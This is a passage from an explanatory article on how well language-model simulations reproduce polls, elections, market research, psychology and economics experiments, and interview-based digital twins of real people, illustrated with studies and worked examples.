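Verasight's June test shows where such errors are largest. Morris and colleagues created 1,000 personas from Census records, used statistical models to guess each one's political attitudes, and ran the prompts on GPT-5.4 (2026). They call the personas digital twins, although none of them represents a single real person's answers. Across the 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 percentage points, but it varied a lot:

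| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress would you vote for? | 1.8 |
| Do you approve of Trump's handling of his job? | 2.1 |
| Do you approve of the new tariffs? | 5.3 |
| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 |
| Would you consider a candidate from a new party? | 10.1 |
| How should Congress trade off taxes, spending and the deficit? | 11.0 |
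| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 |

The first two results are about as good as a real poll. Even a random sample of 1,000 people typically misses a figure of 50% by about 1.3 points. But nobody needs a simulation to estimate Trump's approval, because pollsters have published thousands of results on it, and a person's party and past vote almost determine the answer. The strike in Venezuela happened after GPT-5.4's training, so although the prompt described the event, the model had no information about how much people had heard about it.

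Answers to questions outside politics are even harder to simulate. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports failures on both political and non-political questions. GPT-5.2 (2025) had an average error of 14.5 points on 52 questions about subjects including health care, education and technology.

Some of these numbers would look better if compared with how much human surveys differ from one another. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes research in which the same survey, with the same quotas, gave voting estimates that differed by 10 to 20 points depending on which platform supplied the respondents. The researchers also reported that synthetic data could capture central tendencies similar to those of real respondents. One of the team's two leaders works at Electric Twin, which sells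 simulated audiences. The point about platforms is still fair, because a simulation that misses one panel's result by 7 points may be no further from the truth than another panel would be.

### What improves a simulated poll

Adding more personas does not help much. When Morris and colleagues increased the number from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real survey, a larger sample reduces the error from happening to pick unusual people. Here most of the error comes from mistakes in the model and the guessed attitudes that affect all the personas, so adding more personas doesn't remove it.

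Having the model reason step by step about each persona reduced the error most, from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. GPT-5.4 did no better overall than its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, and combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference. Giving the model a briefing on recent news made most answers worse. The model treated the briefing, which included estimates of national opinion, as instructions for how every persona should answer, so the personas became more alike.

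Another technique is to ask a model directly what share of the public would give each answer, then move the personas part of the way towards that estimate. The software does this by adding the same constant c to every persona's log-odds:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + c

With c = 0.5, a persona with a 50% chance of supporting a policy moves to 62%, and one with a 90% chance moves to 94%. The order of the personas stays the same and no probability goes above 100%. Morris and colleagues chose c so that the average moved halfway to the direct estimate. The adjustment helped on difficult questions about recent events, but the result then combines the sum of individual answers with the model's forecast of the total.

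A simple procedure may work as well as an elaborate one. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow way of generating samples with GPT-5.4. The fast one was at least as accurate, but both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

Country labels also help, up to a point. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which naming the country in the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. A correlation of 0.52 still accounts for only about 27% of the variation between countries.

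### The 2026 Senate elections

Elections allow a cleaner test than surveys, since there is a real result that no model can have read in advance. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive races. They chose the personas to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, and had GPT-6-sol (2026), a leading OpenAI model, give each persona's probability of voting for either candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day:

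| Measure | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The margin is the gap between the two main candidates, so an 8-point error could mean forecasting a tie in a race that ends 54 to 46. The typical error is a root-mean-square, the square root of the average squared error across races, so large misses count for more than in an ordinary average.

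A root-mean-square error combines the lean shared by all the races with the scatter around it. Subtracting the squared lean from the squared error gives the squared scatter, so the scatter was √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 points for the polls. Most of the simulation's disadvantage therefore came from leaning further towards Republicans across all the races. It was only slightly worse than the polls at predicting which races would be closer, and with 14 races, a difference that small could be due to chance.

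Verasight's commercial interest matters less here than in its other tests, because anyone can check the election results. It could still have affected the outcome through the test's design, since a company that sells simulated polls might have worked harder to get accurate results from GPT-6-sol. Nonetheless, the simulation was less accurate than the polls, even though the polls did badly that year and such simulations usually do best on this kind of question.

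James Ransom and Richard Whittle used language models to simulate voters in the June 2026 by-election in Makerfield, a British parliamentary constituency. According to the University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026), most of the models predicted that Reform UK would win, but Labour won by a landslide. GPT-5.4-mini came close to the real result, but Ransom and Whittle point out that nobody could have known beforehand which model to trust. They blame the wrong predictions on the voter profiles, which contained only demographic facts, so the simulated electorate voted according to stereotypes.

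### Why groups move apart or together

Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups, while those in Verasight's 2026 tests understated them. Verasight's Senate simulation got the direction of most group differences right but made them too small, and in its June test, simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too close to an even split. The same model can exaggerate or understate group differences, depending on how researchers collect its answers.

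Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and that the two groups are equally large. The last row of this invented example assumes that the model is too cautious:

| How the result comes about | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 55% |
| Each persona gives its most likely answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
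| Each persona gives cautious probabilities | 65% | 40% | 25 points | 52.5% |

Counting only each simulated respondent's most likely answer doubles the gap between the parties and makes opinion within each party look unanimous. The gap is halved if cautious probabilities are averaged instead. The totals are nearly right in both cases, so researchers who checked only the totals would miss both errors.

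Results like those in the second row can occur in practice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked to pick between two answers picked the same one in all 200 attempts. When the researchers asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly put the split at 70 to 30. Grief-Albert and colleagues similarly found that a tuned model estimated the shares of a population much better than it simulated them.

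The published studies mostly follow this pattern. Verasight's 2026 tests, which used probabilities, understated the differences. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a draft by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), models gave one opinion per persona on 30 policy questions from a large 2021 survey. On a combined measure of political positions, 26 of 27 models put Democrats and Republicans further apart than they really were. But these studies also used different models, questions and profiles, so a test that varied only how it collected answers would be more convincing.

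The profiles may explain part of Verasight's result. In the June test, a separate statistical model guessed each political trait from a persona's demographics and location. If half of a group of similar people are Democrats and half voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, nearly all of the Democrats will have voted for Harris. But if software draws the two traits separately, only about half of the simulated Democrats will have. Each simulated party then includes many people whose party and vote don't match, which pulls its opinions towards the middle even though the overall totals stay the same. This would also explain why errors were larger for parties (10 to 14 points) than for racial and age groups (mostly under 10), which surprised Morris and colleagues. The personas' race and age came from real Census records.

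Simulated answers can exaggerate differences between groups and still vary too little overall. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, found that ChatGPT's simulated answers varied much less than those of real participants in the American National Election Studies. If all simulated Democrats give one answer and all simulated Republicans another, the parties are too far apart and the people within each are too alike, a problem known as flattening.

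### Republicans, and Black Republicans

In the draft by Shor and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash (2025) had a median error of 6.7 points for the public as a whole, but 20.0 points for Democrats and 33.3 for Republicans. The overall error can be much smaller than the error for each party because errors in opposite directions largely cancel, as when a model makes Democrats too supportive of a policy and Republicans too opposed.

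Almost every model in the draft was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats, as in Pew's test. The models relied heavily on a persona's party, and seem to have given Republican personas the standard Republican view on everything. Many real Republicans depart from that view, particularly on questions such as background checks for gun buyers, which large majorities support.

Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do much worse for rarer groups, but their example, Black Republicans, does not support this very well. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) had an average error of 26.9 points for Black Republicans and 29.0 for white Republicans, who are far more numerous. The first figure is somewhat uncertain because the sample included only 121 Black Republicans, but the model's main difficulty seems to be with Republicans in general. The results for Democrats support the claim better, with an average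 error of 20.8 points for Black Democrats and 16.5 for white Democrats.

### The same facts in a different order

A person's opinions do not depend on whether a researcher writes down their age before their party. A model's answers can. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 people and shuffled the order of the facts 100 times, without changing any of the words. They then compared the highest and lowest support for each policy:

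| Policy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life | 21% | 41% |
| Allow abortion only to save the mother's life | 13% | 32% |
| Cut police spending | 36% | 52% |
| Require background checks for gun buyers | 86% | 98% |
| Increase border patrols | 32% | 38% |

These ranges span the two most extreme results out of 100, so they overstate the variation a researcher would normally see. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was between 1.3 and 4.0 points. Some of this variation may be ordinary randomness in the model's output, which researchers could measure by repeating one order 100 times. Even so, somebody who ran the police question once could have reported either a clear majority against cuts or a narrow majority for them. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and newer models may vary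 less.

Bisbee and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of a prompt altered the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. Companies can update a model without changing its name, so researchers may be unable to repeat their own studies.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of the many other choices researchers make: the model, the setting for randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way of collecting answers on a scale. With three options for each, there are 81 ways to run the same simulated survey. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) found that the average error ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model.

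This flexibility makes it easy for researchers to find a version that matches past results, even if they don't mean to cheat. The match is weak evidence of how well that version will do on the next question, because some of the 81 versions would have matched by luck. A much better check is to choose one version in advance and test it on questions nobody has asked yet, as Verasight did with the Senate races.

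Stable results are not necessarily accurate either. The model that picked the same answer 200 times was still 30 points away from the distribution the same model could describe. Repeating a simulated survey can show that the procedure is stable, but checking its accuracy requires a comparison with people.

### Turning written reactions into ratings

Market researchers often ask people how likely they are to buy a product, on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model asked for a number tends to give the same one repeatedly. Semantic similarity rating avoids this by having each persona respond in its own words, then converting the response into a rating.

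The researcher first writes a reference statement for each point on the scale, from "I would definitely not buy this" to "I would definitely buy this". Software then turns the persona's reaction and the five statements into embeddings, the lists of numbers that Smallville's software used to find relevant memories, and measures how close in meaning the reaction is to each statement. Suppose a persona writes that a new toothpaste sounds nice but that it would wait for a sale. One simple way to get a distribution is to subtract the lowest similarity from all five and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

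| Point on the scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (invented) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| After subtracting 0.30 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Share of the rating | 0% | 32% | 42% | 21% | 5% |

The persona's average rating is 3.0, but the distribution also shows its uncertainty. Averaging the distributions across all personas gives the simulated result for the product.

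PyMC Labs, a data science company, developed the method with Colgate-Palmolive. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that they tested it in 2025 on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated rankings of the products reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability, which measures how closely people's answers agree when they repeat a survey. The distributions of simulated ratings also resembled the human ones, with a similarity score above 0.85.

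The ranking result is strong, and companies do need to rank ideas. But like any match of averages, it doesn't require the model to distinguish one shopper from another.

A high similarity score is also easier to get than it sounds. The score equals 1 minus the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions. If 46% of real respondents choose 4 or 5 and 60% of simulated ones do, the score can still be 0.86. That might be accurate enough for choosing between two toothpastes, but not for deciding how much to produce.

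The method also depends on the reference statements. Embeddings capture what a text is about as well as the attitude it expresses, so "I would buy this" and "I would never buy this" can have more similar embeddings than they should. Rewording the statements could change the ratings, and a set that works for toothpaste may work less well for insurance.

Morris and Leff got a less favourable result when they simulated a survey about coffee in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*. The errors averaged 19.8 points, and the simulated consumers reported drinking far more coffee and buying more of the survey's brands than real respondents did. The two results are not directly comparable, because the coffee survey included questions about what people already know, drink and buy, which a product description can't supply. The personal-care surveys asked for reactions to an idea described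 in the prompt. A company with 50 such ideas could reasonably use simulated ratings to drop the weakest before testing the rest on people.

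## Simulated participants in psychology and economics experiments

A company choosing between product ideas wants to know how much a different description would change people's interest. Psychologists and economists answer such questions about cause and effect with experiments. They randomly assign people to conditions, show each group something different and compare the average responses. The treatment effect is the difference in outcome that a condition causes.

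To run an experiment on personas, a researcher assigns each persona to a condition and adds that condition's text to its prompt. The simulated treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers, and the researcher can compare it with the human one. Here is an invented example in which some participants read a message about flu vaccines before saying whether they plan to get vaccinated:

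| | Read the message | Read an unrelated text | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 42% | 4 points |
| Simulation A | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| Simulation B | 44% | 44% | 0 points |

Simulation A gets the effect exactly right even though it would be very inaccurate as a poll, while Simulation B misses the effect completely despite being only 2 points off in each group. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which simulated 11 interventions meant to change people's beliefs, policy support and actions. How well a model reproduced people's answers was a poor guide to how well it reproduced the effects of the interventions.

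One advantage of a simulated experiment over a real one is that software can run the same persona through each condition with no memory of the other. But changing one detail in a prompt can change more than the researcher intended. Suppose half the personas are offered a soft drink for $2 and the other half for $6. Real shoppers in both groups would be in the same shop. A model given only the price might answer as if the $2 drink were sold in a supermarket and the $6 drink in a football stadium, so the groups would differ in more than price. George Gui and Olivier Toubia described this problem and proposed telling the model how the experiment is designed, according to *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026). Researchers usually keep that information from human participants.

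### Four classic experiments

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, were among the first to repeat famous experiments with simulated participants. They proposed a "Turing Experiment", in which a model has to reproduce the results of a whole sample of participants, rather than pass for one person as in Alan Turing's test.

Each persona consisted of only a title and a surname. In an experiment on grammar, the prompt described how Ms. Olson had to judge a sentence and ended with "Ms. Olson indicated that the sentence was". Some of the sentences were ordinary, and others were "garden path" sentences, which are grammatical but look wrong at first, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. The software recorded the model's probabilities for "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", then repeated the procedure with another name.

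The two probabilities don't add up to 100%, because the model could also continue with something else. If they are 60% and 30%, Aher and colleagues discard the other 10% and calculate Ms. Olson's chance of saying "grammatical" as 60/90, or 67%. They adjusted the wording of their prompts until they were discarding little, and only then looked at the results, so that they couldn't favour wordings that gave the expected finding.

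They also simulated players responding to offers in the ultimatum game and participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Milgram's participants believed they were giving a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, while an experimenter told them to go on. In one simulated run, the learner pounds on the wall at 315 volts, and Ms. Wagner asks the experimenter what to do. She is told to treat silence as a wrong answer, and she then presses the stop button.

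The largest model reproduced the main human findings in all three experiments, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The models' training data surely included descriptions of Milgram's experiment, so Aher and colleagues also wrote a new scenario about destructive obedience and their own garden path sentences. But a model may still recognise the kind of experiment and produce the well-known outcome, as with Kosinski's newly written false-belief stories.

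### Personas that know too much

The fourth experiment was about the wisdom of crowds. When many people guess a quantity, their errors partly cancel, so the median guess is often close to the truth even though most individual guesses are far off. Aher and colleagues asked their simulated participants for obscure facts such as the melting point of aluminium. Most participants simulated by the newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave the exact answer, 660°C.

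Aher and colleagues called this hyper-accuracy. It makes a simulated crowd useless for studying how errors cancel, because most of the crowd makes no error. Older models didn't have the problem, so they suspected that it came from the training that makes assistants truthful. The problem also appears in a story GPT-4 wrote for them, in which a five-year-old girl calculates that driving to the moon would take 166 days by dividing the distance in miles by the speed of the family car.

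Newer models have the same problem. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave six models real people's earlier survey answers and had the models simulate those people in experiments on biases in judgement. One experiment tested anchoring, the tendency to give a higher estimate after seeing a high number, by asking how many African countries there are. An anchor can hardly shift the estimate of a participant who already knows the answer, and Qwen 2.5 Max (2025) gave the correct answer of 54 in 99.95% of its responses. Two other models did so more than 90% of the time.

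The simulated participants were also too rational in tasks that didn't depend on factual knowledge. In a guessing task where the best strategy is to pick the likelier outcome every time, they always did so, compared with 30% of people. Around 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in a scenario where it carries risks, but refusal rates in five of the models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. Zhang and Ma looked for 16 effects, and most of the models reproduced between five and seven. DeepSeek V4-Flash, one of the newest, reproduced 11, so the problem may be shrinking, though one model is weak evidence of a trend.

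### Seventy survey experiments

Four famous experiments can't show how often simulations correctly predict the results of ordinary ones. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 experiments from nationally representative surveys in the United States. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes the collection less likely to contain only successful results. GPT-4 (2023) simulated samples of Americans responding to each condition. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85 across 476 treatment effects.

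The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, slightly different numbers from the earlier version. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that combining GPT-4's forecasts with the human ones worked better than using either alone.

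GPT-4's training data may have included the studies' results, so the researchers separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted online by the time that data ended. The correlation stayed high. This is probably the best evidence as of 2026 that simulations can predict new experiments. An older model like GPT-4 suits this test because more of the experiments became public after its training data ended, whereas the training data of a model from late 2026 may cover nearly the whole archive. The test doesn't rule out help from older studies on the same topics. If earlier experiments had found that a certain kind of message works, GPT-4 could apply this to the new study, as a well-read human forecaster would. That is fine for forecasting, but it gives less reason to trust the method on a question nobody has studied.

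Simulated polls were mostly less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. In these experiments, however, accuracy was higher for white and Republican samples, according to Bickley. Both findings can be true because a simulation can misjudge how many Republicans support a policy and still correctly estimate how much a message changes their views.

Results from other collections of experiments are more mixed. Hullman and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues simulated 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but the correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was only about 0.5. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. Some of those effects may be real but too small for the original studies to detect.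 Even so, if a model produces an effect nearly every time, whether or not people show one, its positive results are weak evidence that the effect exists in people.

*The AI interviewer* cites results from the same project in which GPT-4 replicated 76% of main effects and 47% of interactions. An interaction occurs when the effect of one thing depends on another, such as when a message persuades young people but puts off older ones. Researchers often care most about interactions because they show whom a treatment helps.

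*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested how well language models predict the results of experiments that economists had run in everyday settings. *The AI interviewer* reports an accuracy of about 78% over 276 experiments and mentions complex social issues as one limit.

### A high correlation with the wrong effects

According to Bickley, the effects GPT-4 predicted in the *Nature* study were about twice as large as the real ones. This is consistent with the high correlation, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

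A correlation across many experiments can also be high when the predictions within each experiment are bad. In this invented example, two experiments each test three messages:

| Message | Human effect, in points | Simulated effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling, A | 1 | 6 |
| Recycling, B | 2 | 4 |
| Recycling, C | 3 | 2 |
| Donations, D | 11 | 26 |
| Donations, E | 12 | 24 |
| Donations, F | 13 | 22 |

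The correlation is 0.95 because the simulation correctly predicts that messages have much larger effects on donations than on recycling. But the simulated effects are on average twice as large as the real ones, and the simulation ranks the messages in reverse order in both experiments, so a charity that used it to choose among the three messages would pick the least effective one.

The *Nature* study found no results this poor, but it did find lower correlations in 15 megastudies, which are large studies that test many interventions side by side. Pooled expert forecasts had about the same correlations, so picking the best of many similar interventions seems to be hard for experts too.

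The reason the simulated effects are too large is less clear. One plausible explanation is that some survey participants barely look at the message, while a persona's prompt always contains all of it, immediately before the question. Simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones. Psychologists often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers, so halving the standard deviation would double the reported effect even if the averages were correct.

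The exaggeration matters when a researcher uses a simulation to decide how many people to recruit. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who expects twice the real effect will recruit a quarter of the people required. An experiment planned to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect would then have about a 29% chance. Halving the simulated effects would help if the simulation exaggerates the next experiment's effect by the same factor.

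### The 11–20 money request game

Simulations have done worse in games where the best choice depends on what others will choose. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published a simple game of this kind in 2012. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

Someone who doesn't think about the other player will request 20. Someone who expects that will request 19 and hope for 39 in total. A player who expects 19 will request 18, and so on, so the number shows roughly how many steps ahead a player has thought. Arad and Rubinstein's 108 players mostly went two or three steps:

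| Request | Share of people | Share in equilibrium | Average earnings against these people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 5% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 12% | 10% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 30% | 15% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 32% | 20% | 23.0 |
| 16 or less | 20% | 50% | 22.4 at most |

The equilibrium is the mixture of requests at which nobody could gain by changing. The last column shows the average payoff from each request, which is the request plus 20 times the share of people who asked for one shekel more. The most popular request, 17, was also the most profitable, with an average payoff of 17 + 20 × 30% = 23 shekels.

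In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the game 1,000 times each in early 2024. GPT-4 and most of the other advanced models nearly always requested 19 or 20, and some models gave the same number in more than 98% of their answers. GPT-3.5 was the exception. Its requests covered the whole range and were more spread out than people's. No model's distribution was close to the human one.

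Gao and colleagues also changed the rules to compare how people and models responded. In one variant, a request of 20 also earns the bonus if the other player requests 11. People then chose 19 more often and thought fewer steps ahead overall. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers, and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12. In another variant, which makes undercutting equally costly at every number, people's choices hardly changed. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus matched people in this variant, but only because they gave the same answers whatever the rules.

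Details that should be irrelevant had large effects. GPT-4's answers reflected fewer steps of strategic reasoning when the instructions were in Chinese, while GPT-3.5's answers clustered in the middle of the range. Telling a model to play as a human or as a rational player also changed its answers.

The same models had done at least as well as people in the beauty contest, a much more famous game that measures the same kind of reasoning. Gao and colleagues found that every model could recite the instructions of the beauty contest but not those of the money request game. Memorisation therefore probably explains some of the earlier successes, although the games also differ in other ways.

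All of these models are several generations old. Kong and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on two other games, about buying a product of uncertain quality and about crowdfunding. Given only the usual instructions, the models still answered differently from people. Their answers came close when the prompt both explained how the experiment worked and guided the model through the reasoning. Models with stronger reasoning needed less guidance but still needed the explanation, since a model can reason well about a situation it has misunderstood. It is hard for a researcher with a new game to know which guidance leads to human behaviour before any people have played it.

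### Centaur and the dispute about it

Researchers can train a model on what people did instead of describing people to it. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (2024) on written records of 160 psychological experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

Binz and colleagues scored Centaur by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person made, so lower is better. A model that gives 80% to the chosen option scores 0.22 on that choice, and one that gives 50% scores 0.69. Centaur did better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. They tested it on participants and experiments left out of the training data. They also let it run through whole experiments using its own earlier choices, which is a harder test because mistakes can build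 up.

Researchers disagree about what this success means. The preprint presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition, partly because the training had also made the model's internal numbers better at predicting brain scans. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from such a theory and towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that the published version toned down the claim. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether similar behaviour implies similar mechanisms.

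The critics are right that a model can predict behavior without explaining it, just as somebody with enough old tide tables could predict the tides without knowing about the moon. A theory of memory or attention should describe what happens between seeing a problem and answering it, and nobody can read such a description off Centaur's 70 billion parameters. But accurate predictions can still help researchers find a theory. If Centaur predicts choices in some task much better than the best existing theory does, the theory is missing something that can be found. Binz and colleagues tried this by turning a strategy described by a language model into a new cognitive model and testing how well the new model predicted people's choices.

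Centaur's developers wrote that it could simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Gao and colleagues found that it failed to reproduce how people play the money request game, which can be described in a few sentences. This failure refutes the claim that Centaur can simulate any such experiment, but it is little evidence about the model's average accuracy. The only model that matched the human distribution was a version of GPT-4o that Gao and colleagues had trained on human results from the same game, and they think it merely copied those results.

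### Testing a study before people take part

Researchers usually test an experiment on a few people before paying for the full sample. They can use simulated participants in this pilot study even if the simulated answers are inaccurate, because the aim is to find faults in the design.

*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing draft survey questions. It creates 50 personas, puts the questions to them and collects the reasoning the model writes before each answer. It then looks for signs that the personas understood a question differently. One draft survey asked how often people had come across AI-generated content in the past month. A persona unfamiliar with AI reasoned that it would be bad at spotting such content and answered "rarely", while one that knew a lot about AI answered "often". The question mixed up how much AI content people had seen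 with how much they could recognise. The tool suggested asking about content that people *believed* was AI-generated.

The answers alone would not have revealed this, since "rarely" and "often" are both normal replies. Hazra and colleagues argue that a question open to incompatible readings is defective no matter who came up with the readings. In their comparison, the simulated pilots produced more new and useful criticisms than human pilots, at a similar or lower cost. They also produced more than a model that read the design without simulating anyone. Twelve researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful, and it often identified problems that they had otherwise discovered only through human pilots or interviews.

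Personas will misread some questions in ways that no real person would, but a researcher can dismiss those misreadings in a few seconds. The more serious risk is that personas will understand a question that confuses people. Personas that know the melting point of aluminium may also know what a technical term in a questionnaire means. A pilot study with simulated participants that produces no complaints is therefore weak evidence that the study is ready.

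Simulation can also expose gaps in published studies. Software by Liu and colleagues turns a paper's description of an experiment into a program that simulated participants can take part in, and flags anything missing or contradictory. When 12 social scientists each used it on a study they knew well, it flagged 98 issues for them to review. They thought it was most useful for understanding old procedures and trying out new ones, and stressed that the simulated results could not replace human evidence.

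A more ambitious use is to simulate responses to dozens of possible messages and test only the most promising messages on people. The model must then rank similar messages correctly, which the megastudies suggest is harder than predicting which experiments will have large effects. Researchers can still save money this way if they keep a fairly long shortlist. People who want to do harm could also use this method. The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine, and Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still rank the ones it is given.

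## Agents built from interviews with 1,052 people

Most of the personas in these surveys and experiments represented a type of person, so researchers could compare them only with groups. Joon Sung Park, who led the work on Smallville, went on to simulate real individuals, which made it possible to check each simulation against that person's own answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a language model and tested how well it predicted the same people's survey answers, personality scores and choices in games.

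The first version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used GPT-4o (2024) and became known for its 85% figure. The researchers have since dropped some test questions, corrected several errors and rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5 (2026). They originally called their simulations generative agents, but the simulations are closer to digital twins, which are personas built from one real person's answers to predict that person's other answers. Unlike Smallville's residents, they don't make plans or store new experiences.

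### Two hours with an AI interviewer

A recruitment firm found the participants in an online panel, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each person received $60 for the interview and a first round of tests, and $30 for repeating the tests two weeks later. Of the 1,458 people the firm invited back, 1,052 finished the second round. This final group had too few people without a high school diploma (2.3%, against a target of 10.6%) and too many Democrats (35%, against 27%). The researchers also simulated the people who had dropped out, and predicted their answers about 4 percentage points less accurately. The published accuracy is therefore probably a little higher than it would be for Americans in general.

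Park and colleagues took their interview questions from the American Voices Project, because if they had written their own, they might have chosen ones that made their tests easier. The project's script begins with the person's life story and goes on to family, work, health, money, politics and religion. They shortened it to 99 questions, each with a time limit.

Software read each question aloud and transcribed the reply. GPT-4o then either moved on or wrote a follow-up question. If a participant mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, the follow-up might be about favourite trails, but "I am a dentist" needed no follow-up when the question was about occupation. To keep the prompts short, the software gave GPT-4o only its own notes on the participant and the last 5,000 characters of the conversation. The average interview had 82 follow-up questions and about 6,500 words from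 the participant.

In pilot tests, transcripts from the AI interviewer were as useful for predicting survey answers as those from human interviewers, but the comparison included only 25 interviews by the AI and 10 by people.

### From a transcript to an answer

The whole interview transcript fits in the prompt, whereas Smallville's software had to select a few memories each time. In the first version of the study, GPT-4o also wrote notes on each transcript in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. In the political scientist role, it noted that one Republican participant supported abortion rights and legal marijuana, which would help with questions where his party alone would be a misleading guide. For each survey question, the model selected the most relevant expert, and the software added that expert's notes to the transcript. The model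 then described the sort of person who would choose each option, gave reasons why this participant might choose it, and predicted the answer.

Claude Opus 5.5 does equally well without the notes or the written reasoning steps. Its prompt contains the transcript, up to four questions with their options, and an instruction to answer exactly as the participant would. Answering all 244 questions for one participant costs about $0.72.

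Sometimes the model only has to find the answer in the transcript. For example, a participant who has been on disability benefits for 17 years has no supervisor at work. Opus 5.5 read 200 of the interviews and judged that they stated the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and gave enough information to reasonably infer another 31%. On the remaining questions, the interview-based simulations were still about 5 points more accurate than simulations given only demographic facts.

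Much shorter interviews might be nearly as good. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the main survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. However, a random fifth of a two-hour interview still touches on many subjects, unlike the first 24 minutes. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so accuracy depended far more on the content of people's answers than on their wording.

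### What the 85% means

The main test was the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey about subjects such as public spending, religion and abortion. When participants answered its questions again after two weeks, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Normalised accuracy divides the simulation's accuracy by this repeat rate, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that the simulation gets 85% of the answers right. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that matches 68% scores 68 / 80 = 85%. With Opus 5.5, the results for 150 GSS questions were:

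| Source of the predictions | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
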